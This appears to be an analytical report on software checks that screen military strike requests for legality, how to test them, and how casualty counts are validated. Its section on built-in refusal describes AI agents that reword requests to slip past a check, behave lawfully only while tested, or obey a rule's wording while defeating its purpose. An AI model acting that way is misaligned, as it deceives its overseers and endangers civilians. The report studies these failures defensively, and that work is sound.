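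An effects check fits Scanlon's view well, as long as it never counts civilian fear as a military advantage. A designer who agrees with Scanlon would still have to consider purpose, because Articles 37, 51(2) and 54 make it part of the law. Bratman's account is more useful than Scanlon's for finding evidence of purpose.

### Three ways to handle purpose in a check

The simplest design requires the officer to state the purpose in writing. This catches careless admissions and leaves a claim that investigators can examine later, but it is easy to defeat. The second officer at the factory will type "stop shell production". Elizabeth Anscombe complained in *War and Murder* (1961) that people abused double effect by treating intention as a little speech they could make to themselves, and a text box encourages the same abuse.

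The form could make lying harder by asking what result would count as success, and whether the officer would still want the strike if the flats were empty. An officer who answers yes has no obvious reason to refuse a plan that does the same damage after the residents have left.

A second design infers purpose from the target, weapon and timing. Suppose bombing the factory at 2 a.m. would do the same damage as bombing it at noon, but with 11 expected casualties instead of 33. If the officer insists on noon and gives no military reason, the choice is evidence of a bad purpose, though it might also reflect carelessness or the danger from air defences at night. One such choice is weak evidence, but thirty such choices in forty strikes would be hard to explain without a bad purpose.

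Software that infers an intent to spread terror will raise many false alarms because few officers are likely to have that intent. Suppose 5 requests in 1,000 are meant to spread terror, and the software flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 4 of those 5 and about 50 of the others, so only about 7% of its flags will be right. That is too few to justify automatic refusal, but reviewing 54 requests is manageable. Officers may learn to avoid the flags, but the easiest way to do so is to choose a less harmful hour, which protects civilians even if the officer's purpose doesn't change.

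The third design leaves the judgment of purpose to a human reviewer. The software reports "purpose not assessed", so it does not claim a check it has not made. The reviewer can question the officer and notice an evasive answer, but may share the officer's aims or work for the commander who set them. The reviewer should therefore come from outside the chain of command that requested the strike and record a reason for the decision.

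The reviewer's judgment is the best basis for a verdict, and the officer's stated purpose and rejected alternatives can supply the evidence. The stated purpose gives the reviewer a claim to test, and the rejected alternatives show whether the officer acted on it. The software can still stop an attack without waiting for the reviewer when the officer admits an unlawful purpose, or when burning a field would starve the town whatever the purpose was. The software can do less about perfidy, because the deception usually happens before anyone fires. The reviewer therefore needs the plan for the whole operation, including who will carry a white flag.

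## Combining the two checks and settling disagreements

A human reviewer is the best judge of an officer's purpose, but a force that attacks hundreds of targets a day has no time to question every officer. The two checks can pick out the requests that need a reviewer. Each check either passes a request or flags it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Wording check | Effects check | Example | What it suggests | What should follow |
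|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | "Neutralise the command node", with an estimate of 0 | No sign of a violation, if the data are right | Proceed to the commander's normal approval |
| Objects | Objects | "Hit the clinic", with an estimate of 11 | The attack is probably unlawful | Hold, send to a lawyer, and release only if the facts or the plan change |
| Objects | Passes | "Hit the clinic", where the database shows an empty building | A careless label, an outdated record or an unlawful purpose | Hold and ask for facts; send any unlawful purpose to a lawyer |
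| Passes | Objects | "Neutralise the command node", with an estimate of 11 | Harm that the request leaves out, or a wrong record | Hold, look for a less harmful option, then send to the commander |

Either check can hold a request because an attack has to satisfy every rule. A low casualty estimate doesn't excuse an attack meant to starve a town. Averaging the two risk scores removes this protection. A request that scores 0.9 for wording and 0.1 for effects would average 0.5, and so would pass if the cut-off were 0.6.

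When only the wording check flags a request, the data may be wrong. If the officer writes "clinic" and the database lists the building as empty, an analyst should find out which is correct. If the clinic is open, the analyst corrects the record and runs the effects check again. If it has closed, the request can go ahead under a corrected label, but the original text should stay in the log. Otherwise officers will learn to clear a flag by deleting a word. A request to bomb the waterworks "to get the townspeople moving" goes straight to a lawyer, because no new fact will justify it.

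When only the effects check finds a problem, the software should first try other warheads, aimpoints and strike times. If none of them reduces the expected harm enough, the commander has to weigh that harm against the military advantage. Passing the wording check is no reason to doubt the harm estimate, since a neutrally worded request would probably pass whether or not the clinic was full.

### What the combination catches

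The rates in this example are invented. Suppose officers submit 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unlawful, 10 because of their effects and 10 because of their purpose. The officers write in neutral staff language, so the wording check catches only 30% of each kind. The effects check catches 80% of the requests that are unlawful because of their effects and 10% of those that are unlawful because of their purpose. The wording check wrongly flags 3% of the 980 lawful requests, and the effects check wrongly flags 6%.

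If the two checks' errors are independent, the chance that both miss an attack is the product of their miss rates. For attacks with unlawful effects, that is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the checks together catch 8.6 of the 10. For attacks with an unlawful purpose, it is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so they catch 3.7 of the 10. The total is about 12 of 20, compared with 6 for the wording check alone and 9 for the effects check alone. Together, the checks also hold 8.8% of lawful requests (1 − 0.97 × 0.94), or about 86 of the 980.

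| Outcome | Unlawful requests | Lawful requests | Share unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both object | 2.7 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Only the wording check objects | 3.3 | 27.6 | 11% |
| Only the effects check objects | 6.3 | 57.0 | 10% |
| Both pass | 7.7 | 893.6 | 0.9% |

Holding requests only when both checks flag them would stop fewer than two lawful attacks but let through 17 of the 20 unlawful ones. About nine in ten requests flagged by just one check are lawful, so the officer should get a question rather than a refusal. Of the 7.7 unlawful requests that pass both checks, 6.3 have an unlawful purpose.

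If the officers wrote plainly, and the wording check caught 90% of each kind, the two checks together would catch about 19 of the 20. That is nearly seven more than with neutral wording, and the improvement comes entirely from how the officers write. If the wording stayed neutral, even an effects check that never missed unlawful effects would catch only 1.4 more. A form that requires officers to state what the building is and who uses it may therefore help more than a better blast model.

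The figure of 19 is too high, though, because officers with an unlawful purpose have the most reason to hide it. If only the officers who had misjudged the effects worded their requests plainly, the checks would catch 9.8 of the first kind and 3.7 of the second, or about 13.5 in all.

The checks would hold about 99 of the 1,000 requests, seven lawful for every unlawful one. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 33 hours. If all 1,000 requests came in one day, the pace of the first day of the war with Iran, a held request would arrive every 15 minutes, and at least two reviewers would have to be on duty at all times.

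### When both checks make the same mistake

The errors of two checks are seldom fully independent. If the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the violations, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose each check misses 20% of the requests it should catch, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Both checks will miss the same request 4% of the time if *ρ* is 0, 12% if it is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1, in which case the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

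A shared database is the most likely cause of such a correlation. Suppose the wording check looks up the grid reference to see whether the officer's label is right. At Minab, the officer's label, the wording check and the effects check would then all have relied on the same outdated entry for the school, so one source would have looked like three in agreement.

The same thing can happen in the invented example. Suppose the two attacks with unlawful effects that the effects check misses both involve wrong database entries that the wording check also relies on. Any such attack the wording check catches is then among the eight the effects check has already caught, so the combined total for that kind of violation is 8 instead of 8.6. Shared errors also make an objection from both checks weaker evidence of a violation. If the no-strike list still shows a clinic that closed last year, both checks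 may object to a lawful attack because of that entry.

A designer can reduce the overlap by giving the wording check other sources, such as commercial maps and analysts' notes, but separate sources will disagree more often and cause more false blocks. The wording check should also finish before it receives the casualty estimate, because a language model that has just read "0 casualties" may judge the order more leniently. The output should at least name any database entry that both verdicts depend on.

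### Setting the limit before the estimate

A commander who receives a case from the effects check has to decide how much harm the target is worth. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, argues that people can often decide this in advance. The paper is about the ethics of autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without further human action, but its argument also applies to a check on someone else's order.

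Zając divides the proportionality test into three parts: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage, and judging whether the damage is excessive. Different people can do these at different times. Software can do the first, which Zając calls "physics, not ethics". People do the other two beforehand and use the results to set a limit, which the software compares with its estimate.

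No weighing is needed in places without civilians, which for Zając include most naval and almost all air combat. For a particular target, a commander who understands its importance sets the limit a few hours ahead. For common equipment such as tanks, a staff sets one limit for each type and sector and revises it every few days. Zając calls this a "price tag". How soon each limit should expire depends on the target, since a railway will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, while a building can stop being the centre of the enemy's defence within an hour.

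The legal scholar Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar is worth at a particular moment. Zając replies that people can judge this a few hours ahead, and that if they couldn't, nobody could lawfully fire a torpedo, because it also takes time to arrive. Louise Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that an exact number is impossible, but thinks reasonable people would accept that killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one usually is not.

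Another critic, Daniele Amoroso, thinks price tags trivialise the judgement and leave out indirect harm, such as deaths after a strike cuts off a city's electricity. Zając wants those deaths counted, and proposes that staffs map power stations and waterworks beforehand and load the maps into the software. Zając answers the complaint that a formula is inhuman by saying that hospitals already use preset formulas for emergency triage, and health services use them to distribute vaccines.

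The reply to Doswald-Beck is a better argument for two limits than for one. People may agree about 1 death and about 100, but they will disagree about many of the numbers in between. A weapon that has lost contact with its commander should refrain from attacking in all of those disputed cases. When a commander can be reached, a legality check can refer these cases to them. For a tank, for example, the check might approve an estimate of 0 or 1 deaths, send 2 to 9 to the commander, and send anything higher to both the commander and a lawyer.

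Zając retells a case that belongs in the middle band. An American captain was under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways to get the occupants out of a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and her child were inside, and both died. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one, which would just about allow the strike if the wounded men would otherwise have died. An accurate estimate of two deaths would not have settled the matter for someone who rejects Hurka's ratio.

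A limit set in advance still depends on how the target is labelled. A burnt-out tank labelled "tank" gets the same limit as a working one, though destroying it gains almost nothing. Zając accepts that a weapon might make this mistake and leaves commanders to allow for it.

### When data are missing

Sometimes a check can't return a verdict because an input has expired or is missing. The software can then block the request, pass it or escalate it to a person. Suppose 100 requests rely on expired database entries and 3 of them would be unlawful (these figures are invented too). Blocking them all prevents the three violations but also stops 97 lawful attacks. Passing them all takes no time but lets three unlawful attacks through, any of which might hit a school. Escalating them all takes another 33 hours of reviewers' time, and it helps only if the reviewers can obtain the missing fact, because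 otherwise they would be guessing from the same expired entry the software has.

The right choice depends on which information is missing. If nobody knows whether a building is civilian, the legal presumption of civilian status supports a block until someone finds out. If the officer hasn't stated the military advantage, the software should return the request, since the officer can probably supply it in a minute.

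The law is less clear when the facts are complete but the commander can't decide whether the harm is excessive. As Zając explains, Yoram Dinstein reads "excessive" as covering only cases where the disproportion is beyond doubt, so a commander in doubt may attack. Adil Haque argues that ethics requires the opposite, because harming civilians is wrong unless the attacker has decisive reason to think it justified. The designer has to ask the armed force which default it wants and print that choice in the output.

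Escalation also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. A planned strike on a bunker can wait until tomorrow, so it should not go ahead without an answer. Waiting is not an option when troops are under fire, and Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) warns that a weapon which wrongly refuses a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. In that situation the commander on the scene should decide, and the screen and log should both show "not assessed".

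### Refusal built into the AI

Both checks so far work outside the system that plans the attack. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building refusal into the system itself. They argue that an AI agent that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer should be loyal to the person it works for only within the law. Its developers should, in their view, design it to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They call the alternative, an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its user, an "AI henchman".

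O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI agents is strongest in government. Fear of prosecution restrains human officials, but an AI agent can't go to prison. An aspiring dictator also needs soldiers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse to help, and AI agents that obey illegal orders would remove that obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from certain government roles unless someone has shown that the agents reliably follow the law.

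In targeting, a law-following planner could discard unlawful options before anyone submitted a request. A henchman told to get a strike approved could instead rephrase the request until it passed the wording check.

The proposal doesn't specify what the agent should do when the law is unclear. It could predict how a court would rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. They also ask whether a refusing agent would intrude on the US president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. Someone has to choose whose interpretation the agent follows, and that choice determines which actions it treats as unlawful. In the case of the boat strikes, an agent that accepted the Justice Department's reported opinion would treat cocaine as a military objective, while one that interpreted the treaties itself might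 refuse.

Purpose is another difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could count as following some laws if it never performs the forbidden act, whatever its mental state. That works for a disproportionate attack, where the harm is the problem, but not for an attack meant to spread terror, because the unlawful purpose usually belongs to the commander and the act may look like any other strike.

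A more basic doubt is whether training can make an agent follow the law reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently once oversight weakens. The paper cites experiments in which models recognised an evaluation and adjusted their behaviour to pass it. An agent might also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. If told not to attack hospitals, it might propose bombing the power station that supplies one. An effects check would catch this only if it counted the patients who would die without electricity.

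International humanitarian law mostly regulates how people use weapons, not how engineers design them. Lawfare therefore argues that built-in refusal has the most scope where rules on use can't ensure compliance, for instance because an agent acts with little supervision. Even there, the designer of a legality check should treat the agent's refusal as one more objection, and shouldn't treat the absence of a refusal as evidence that the attack is lawful. The effects check should run on software separate from the planner's, so that a fault in the planner doesn't disable the check too.

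### Whether people heed the check

An objection prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. In the invented example, the checks catch 12 unlawful requests, but if reviewers release half of them, only 6 are stopped. Reviewers can also be wrong to overrule a system. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

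Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether such information changes decisions to shoot, and published the results in the Australian Army Journal as *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In their experiments, held in August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers each played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

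Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, from a set of 24 scenarios. In one series a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software, and some had none.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference, but the object in the stranger's hands often did. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper cabin clips the trainees chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera. Their mistakes in the camera clips meant shooting at an unarmed person.

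The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. In those same clips, correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by about half or cut them by about a third, given the margin of error. The researchers had also told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some to ignore them.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found nearly the opposite. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. When it agreed, they kept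 their answer 98.8% of the time.

The difference probably depends largely on what people could see. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger while they decided, whereas the people in the drone simulation had to rely on an uncertain memory. Those who changed their minds had also been less confident to begin with. A commander can't see how many people are asleep in a block of flats, so a casualty estimate is more like the robot's advice than like a label on a video. Commanders may therefore accept a wrong estimate too readily, especially one that wrongly passes an attack, because it agrees with what they already want to do. People gave up an "enemy" identification more readily than a "civilian" one, which is more encouraging for a check meant to stop attacks.

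Training may help. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 members of the public. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers suspect that military education explains this but can't prove it, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited completed the survey. They also cite earlier research in which people made more errors by over-relying on software when it was consistently accurate. An accurate check could therefore make its users less alert to the violations it misses.

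Screen design can counter both problems. The software can ask commanders how many civilians they expect before it shows its own estimate, so that a large gap in either direction prompts a question. It can also back an objection with a reason the commander can verify, such as "commercial map shows a school here", instead of showing a red light that the commander can only trust or ignore. For a serious objection, the weapon should stay locked until a named person enters a reason for releasing it, which takes only a few seconds in an emergency.

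## Testing the checks before and during use

A reviewer can judge an attack that either check has flagged, but few people re-examine an attack that both have passed. To learn how many unlawful attacks pass both checks, a force has to test the checks on cases it already knows to be lawful or unlawful, and count the dead and injured after real strikes.

### Changing the words or changing a fact

Two simple tests cover much of what needs testing, and both use pairs of requests that differ in one respect. A paraphrase test changes the wording but keeps the scene, weapon and hour fixed, so the verdict should stay the same. A changed-fact test keeps the wording and changes one fact about the scene, which should change the verdict.

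For a paraphrase test on the clinic, the tester might write "hit the clinic", "strike the medical post" and "engage the outpatient facility", translate each into French and add some spelling mistakes. Software that blocks one version and passes another is reacting to vocabulary. The tester can add "neutralise the command node" but should score it separately, because it also leaves out the fact that the target is a clinic.

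An effects check that takes no free text should pass this test easily. It may still depend on words that people choose from a menu, such as the building type and the rating of the target's value, so the tester should vary those too.

In a changed-fact test, the tester submits "destroy the building at this grid reference" twice, once when the building is a barracks and once when it is a school with 30 pupils inside. If the verdict stays the same, the check either ignores the fact or never receives it. To find out which, the tester can make the change in two places. Editing the database entry shows whether the software responds to the entry. Changing the simulated building, and leaving sensors and staff to notice, shows whether the change gets recorded in the database. A test that only edited the database would not have exposed the fault behind the Minab strike.

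The changed fact has to matter in law. Repainting the barracks' front door, for example, should not change the verdict. Testers can also raise the number of civilians in steps, say 0, 2, 5, 10 and 30. Lawyers may disagree about how many civilians should turn a pass into a block, but wherever the right limit lies, the software is faulty if adding civilians, with nothing else changed, turns a block into a pass.

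| Software under test | When only the words change | When only one fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that blocks everything | The verdict never changes, which is correct | The verdict never changes, which is wrong |
| A keyword filter | The verdict changes if a synonym replaces a listed word | The verdict never changes |
| A language model that reads only the order | The verdict sometimes changes | The verdict never changes |
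| An effects check that uses the officer's labels | The verdict can change with the label | The verdict may not change until the officer changes the label |
| An effects check with an outdated database | The verdict never changes | The verdict changes if the tester edits the database, but not if only the building changes |

A paraphrase score therefore means little without the matching score for changed facts.

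### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers run 300 independent paraphrase trials and the verdict never changes. This rules out only rates of changed verdicts above about 1%, with 95% confidence, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of seeing no changes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After *n* trials without a change, the upper limit on the rate at the same confidence is about 3/*n*.

Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that pace, a 1% rate means that the verdicts on up to about 10 requests a day depend on phrasing. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, so the same rate would have affected about 130 of them. Testers would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the limit to one request a day, and about 90,000 to lower it to one a month.

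Software can easily produce 90,000 rewordings, but testers have more need of different scenes, because rewordings of the same scene are not independent trials. If the 300 trials consist of 30 scenes with ten wordings each, and the ten wordings of a scene nearly always get the same result, the test provides little more information than 30 trials. The upper limit is then about 10%, or 100 requests a day.

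Testing with random rewordings also understates the danger from an officer who keeps rewording a blocked request. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of turning a block into a pass, 20 attempts have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. A better test has a language model rewrite each blocked request until one version passes, and counts the attempts.

Only some of the ten changed verdicts a day would allow an unlawful attack. If 20 of every 1,000 requests are unlawful, as in the invented example used for combining the checks, and 1% of those get the wrong verdict because of their wording, about one unlawful request would be approved every five days. The true figure could be higher, because verdicts on requests close to the limit are the most likely to change, and many unlawful requests may be close to it.

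Testing can continue during use. The software can check every live request in five extra wordings before it returns a verdict, and hold the request if any of them produces a different verdict. On a day with 1,000 requests, that adds 5,000 trials on real scenes rather than invented ones.

### Removing, ageing and corrupting the data

An effects check can pass both tests on clean data and still fail in a war, where data are rarely clean. Testers should therefore corrupt its inputs deliberately, first one at a time and then in combination.

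The simplest way to damage the data is to remove an item, such as the population density for flats, the date of an image or the no-strike list for one district. The software should return "cannot assess" and name the missing item. Testers should check that it does not treat the blank as zero. If it does, a missing density figure turns the earlier calculation for the block of flats into 600 × 0 × 0.25 = 0 casualties, and the attack passes.

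To test how the software handles ageing data, the tester changes only the dates, moving them back by 30 days, 100 days and seven years. The software should warn as each input passes its own time limit. A harder test loads the whole database as it stood several years ago and compares the resulting verdicts with those from freshly verified records. If 1% of verdicts are wrong with one-year-old data and 6% with five-year-old data, the force can use those error rates to set an expiry date instead of picking a round number such as 90 days.

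Corrupted values should be plausible, because almost any software will reject a negative number of occupants. A tester could give a school the function code of a naval facility, move a set of coordinates by 400 metres or divide the number of occupants by ten. The software can detect some of these errors only by consulting another source, and the test can show whether that source is separate. If corrupting the target database also removes the school from the no-strike list, the list depends on that database and can't serve as an independent check.

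The dangerous result is a wrong verdict with no warning. Suppose a tester damages 200 records. The software warns about 120, gives the right verdict on 50 despite the damage, and silently gives the wrong verdict on 30, a silent error rate of 15%. The tester should also run the undamaged versions of the same records to count false warnings.

### Comparing predicted with actual casualties

None of these tests shows whether a prediction of 11 casualties is accurate. Checking that requires saving the estimate before the strike and carefully counting casualties afterwards. The comparison has to cover many strikes. A single strike proves little, because an estimate of 3 may be the average of a one-in-four chance of 12 casualties and a three-in-four chance of none.

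Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes with an estimate of 0.5 casualties each, or 50 in total, and investigators later count 80. If each casualty were an independent event, chance would typically move the total by about 7 (√50), so 80 would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. But casualties come in groups. If every strike that harms anyone harms ten people, the force should expect five such strikes, give or take about 2.2, so chance would typically move the total by about 22. A count of 80 would then be only mildly surprising. A 60% excess would reach twice the typical chance variation only after about 220 strikes.

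The comparison of predicted and actual casualties should use the central estimate, because the official method deliberately assumes maximum population densities. It should also allow for the fact that commanders mostly approve strikes with low estimates, some of which are low only by mistake. Actual casualties in approved strikes will therefore tend to exceed the predictions, even if the method is right on average across all requests.

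When the figures differ, investigators also need to know why. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a short standard report for every suspected case of civilian harm, preferably within 24 hours. The report would include whether the force had anticipated the harm, whether it had misidentified the target, whether the place was on the no-strike list and whether a weapon had malfunctioned. A designer could use these answers, but not a total of dead and injured, to tell a wrong blast-radius estimate from a faulty database.

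### What reviews found about the US military

McNerney and colleagues, from the research organisations RAND and CNA, carried out an independent review required by Congress. They describe a US instruction on combat assessment, which means judging what a strike achieved. Since March 2019, the instruction has required commanders to assess collateral damage after a strike, which was previously optional. In this assessment, analysts compare the damage with the estimate made before the strike.

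On paper, then, the military makes the comparison, but in practice, as McNerney and colleagues explain, analysts assess collateral damage when the first look at the results shows that some occurred. If nobody notices civilians before or just after the strike, analysts will probably not do the assessment unless someone sees damage to a building that was not the target. The comparison therefore omits many of the cases in which an estimate of zero was wrong. The researchers finished in February 2021, and practice may have changed since.

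Comparing figures after one strike is also different from using thousands of comparisons to correct the method. A 2010 Joint Staff study called for validating the method with real-world data. A 2018 follow-up, co-written by Larry Lewis of CNA, found that the estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data", according to Defense Daily. Lewis told the publication that nobody in the Pentagon championed such work and that it had no dedicated resources. He also described a systematic problem in which strikes on buildings kill civilians whom nobody anticipated when approving the strike.

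Defense Daily also reports that the Pentagon says its method is rigorous and routinely updated with analysis of weapons and strikes. Both accounts could be true, because measuring how far fragments fly makes the radius more accurate but doesn't show how many people were in the cellar.

Sometimes there is little or nothing to compare. Before the Mosul strike that killed more than 100 civilians, planners did not make even an informal estimate for the building because snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops. The US investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would have refused it if he had known how many civilians were inside.

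US Special Operations Command has built a tool that links each of the command's strikes or raids to the collateral damage estimate, the weapon, the later damage assessment and any outside reports of casualties. McNerney and colleagues suggest it as a model for the whole military but expect it to be hard to scale up for a large war.

### How missed deaths flatter an effects check

Suppose an effects check predicts 100 civilian casualties over a year and the true number is 300. If investigators find only a third of them, the official count is 100 and the check looks perfect. A second check that correctly predicted 300 would seem to overestimate casualties threefold, so a force that trusted the official count would choose the less accurate check.

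Undercounting on this scale is realistic. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which assessments from air video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them. They also cite a review of 191 confirmed incidents in Iraq and Syria, all but 23 of which US military sources had helped to identify. Yet the Pentagon identified 58% of the casualties it counted from 2015 to 2017 through outside reports. Military sources were good at detecting a few people killed in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse at detecting the larger numbers killed inside buildings. An effects check also depends most on a guess about who is present when the target is a building.

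The standard of proof adds to the problem. Officially, the military accepts a report of civilian casualties if it is more likely than not to be true. But McNerney and colleagues found that for strikes on buildings, officials often rejected reports unless military images or video showed the casualties. In March 2017, for example, US forces struck a school near Raqqa, Syria, that they believed held 30 Islamic State fighters. The military first rejected reports of civilian deaths because it had no photo or video evidence, then reversed that decision after Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the area. For all of Syria in 2019, the US military counted 21 civilian deaths, while outside estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118.

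A wrong estimate can make its own error harder to detect. If the software predicts no civilian casualties, staff have less reason to look for any, and if none are reported, the prediction counts as correct.

Random audits break this circle. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, each with an estimate of zero civilian casualties, then picks 100 at random and investigates each thoroughly, whether or not anyone has complained. If investigators find civilian casualties in five, the best estimate is that 50 of the 1,000 strikes caused them, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 110. Investigators would need witnesses, site visits or hospital records, since another video of the roof would not be enough given how much video missed in Afghanistan. Where they cannot get this evidence, they should record the result as unknown, not zero.

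The count should also be a range. The minimum would be the number of deaths that military information confirms, and the maximum would add those that it can neither confirm nor rule out. McNerney and colleagues recommend this approach, which a Joint Staff review had already proposed in 2018. If an effects check predicted 100 deaths and the range was 90 to 350, nobody could call the prediction accurate just because it was close to the minimum.

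The official figures in the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) are far from sufficient for such a test. The report counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen. Another 15 incidents there were still under assessment on 1 February 2026. The units involved made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses for the three strikes because the area was contested. The published table gives the place, date and casualties of each strike but not the estimate made beforehand.

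Official counts can also depend on the status assigned to the dead, as with the boat strikes. A tester should therefore compare the number of deaths the software predicted with the number that occurred, and separately check whether it classified the people correctly.

### Fewer people to do the counting

The Pentagon had been building the database that these comparisons need, a platform for managing data on civilian harm. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the platform was on track to start on 1 October 2025. It was part of a plan with 11 objectives, seven of which the Pentagon had mostly completed by February 2025. That month, two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. Although the Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, Pentagon departments and commands stopped funding the platform. They had not fully met any of the objectives by the end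 of the 2025 fiscal year.

On the day in May 2026 when the inspector general's findings became public, the top US commander in the Iran war said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the cancelled database could have served that purpose.

The military's main centre of expertise also shrank, from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The department calls this a cut of about two-thirds, but by these figures it is more than three-quarters. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that two defence officials confirmed the number was still nine in July and said the remaining staff could not investigate major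 incidents such as Minab. If each thorough audit took one investigator two weeks, nine people working only on audits would need about 22 weeks to complete the 100 in the example above.

### Faster validation and accurate validation

Before and during the cuts, the centre worked on two tools for Maven. One is a civilian-environment layer for use in targeting and planning. It adds data about civilians to the map that commanders and their staffs share. The other is an AI assistant that helps staff analyse such data. In a trial at one Army exercise, Scarlet Dragon, the assistant cut by 97% the time civil affairs staff needed to validate information about the civilian environment.

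The 97% time saving applies to the assistant, not to the map layer. With that saving, a 100-minute task takes three minutes, so the same staff can validate about 33 times as many entries in the same time. The Department of War gives no accuracy figure to show how many wrong entries the staff catch.

Whether the extra speed protects civilians depends on how the force uses it. Suppose staff can validate 30 target entries a day by hand and 1,000 with the assistant, that 5% of unvalidated entries are wrong, and that 2% are still wrong after validation by either method. If the force would attack 1,000 targets a day anyway, the assistant reduces the number of wrong entries the force acts on each day from about 49 to 20. If the force attacks only validated targets, the assistant raises that number from 0.6 to 20, because it allows far more attacks. Shoker and Dorsey worry about this second outcome,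 warning that tools for protecting civilians may come under the same pressure for speed as the rest of targeting. They also note that nobody has independently verified the claims made for these two tools.

A fair trial would measure accuracy directly. Testers could plant errors in 25 of 500 entries, then have one group validate the set by hand while a comparable group uses the assistant. They would count the planted errors each group missed and the correct entries each wrongly rejected. They could collect these figures with little extra work during an exercise that already times the staff.

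### Testing under operational conditions

Even an accurate tool can fail when tired people use it in a hurry. Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies mostly test their models in controlled, static settings, which show little about how the models perform in a hierarchy under time pressure. They want testers to evaluate the model together with its data, screens and users, the chain of command, and the pace of decisions. Published refusal benchmarks, which send a model one prompt at a time, test only the model. Witnesses at a hearing in Washington raised a similar concern about pace, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

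Laboratory tests are still useful, though the criticism is sound. A check whose result changes in the laboratory when a synonym replaces a word in the request is unlikely to do better in a command post. Laboratory tests can rule out bad software cheaply, so only software that passes them needs to be tested in an expensive exercise.

In 2024, DARPA began a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) that could supply some of the material. Its published aim is to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it, not to build weapons. The plan includes using software to generate many variations of a scenario at increasing difficulty. These would suit changed-fact tests well if each step changes only one fact. They would not by themselves show how a human reviewer performs at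 the end of a night shift.

Congress could ask for results of this kind. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) contains proposed questions for members to ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

An exercise can test software and reviewers together if the organisers add requests with known answers to the queue. Suppose the software flags 80% of the planted violations, and reviewers with 20 minutes for each case uphold 90% of those flags. The system then stops 72% of the violations. Now suppose the pace rises until reviewers have 20 seconds for each case, which is reportedly how long some Israeli soldiers had to validate a target in Gaza. If the reviewers uphold only 60% of the flags, the system stops 48% of the violations. A test of the software alone would miss this drop, because the software flags 80% in both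 cases.

The same method can work during a war. Airport security software already inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert. A targeting system could similarly plant a few false requests a day, as long as each one points to a place that doesn't exist and carries a hidden code that no weapon will accept.
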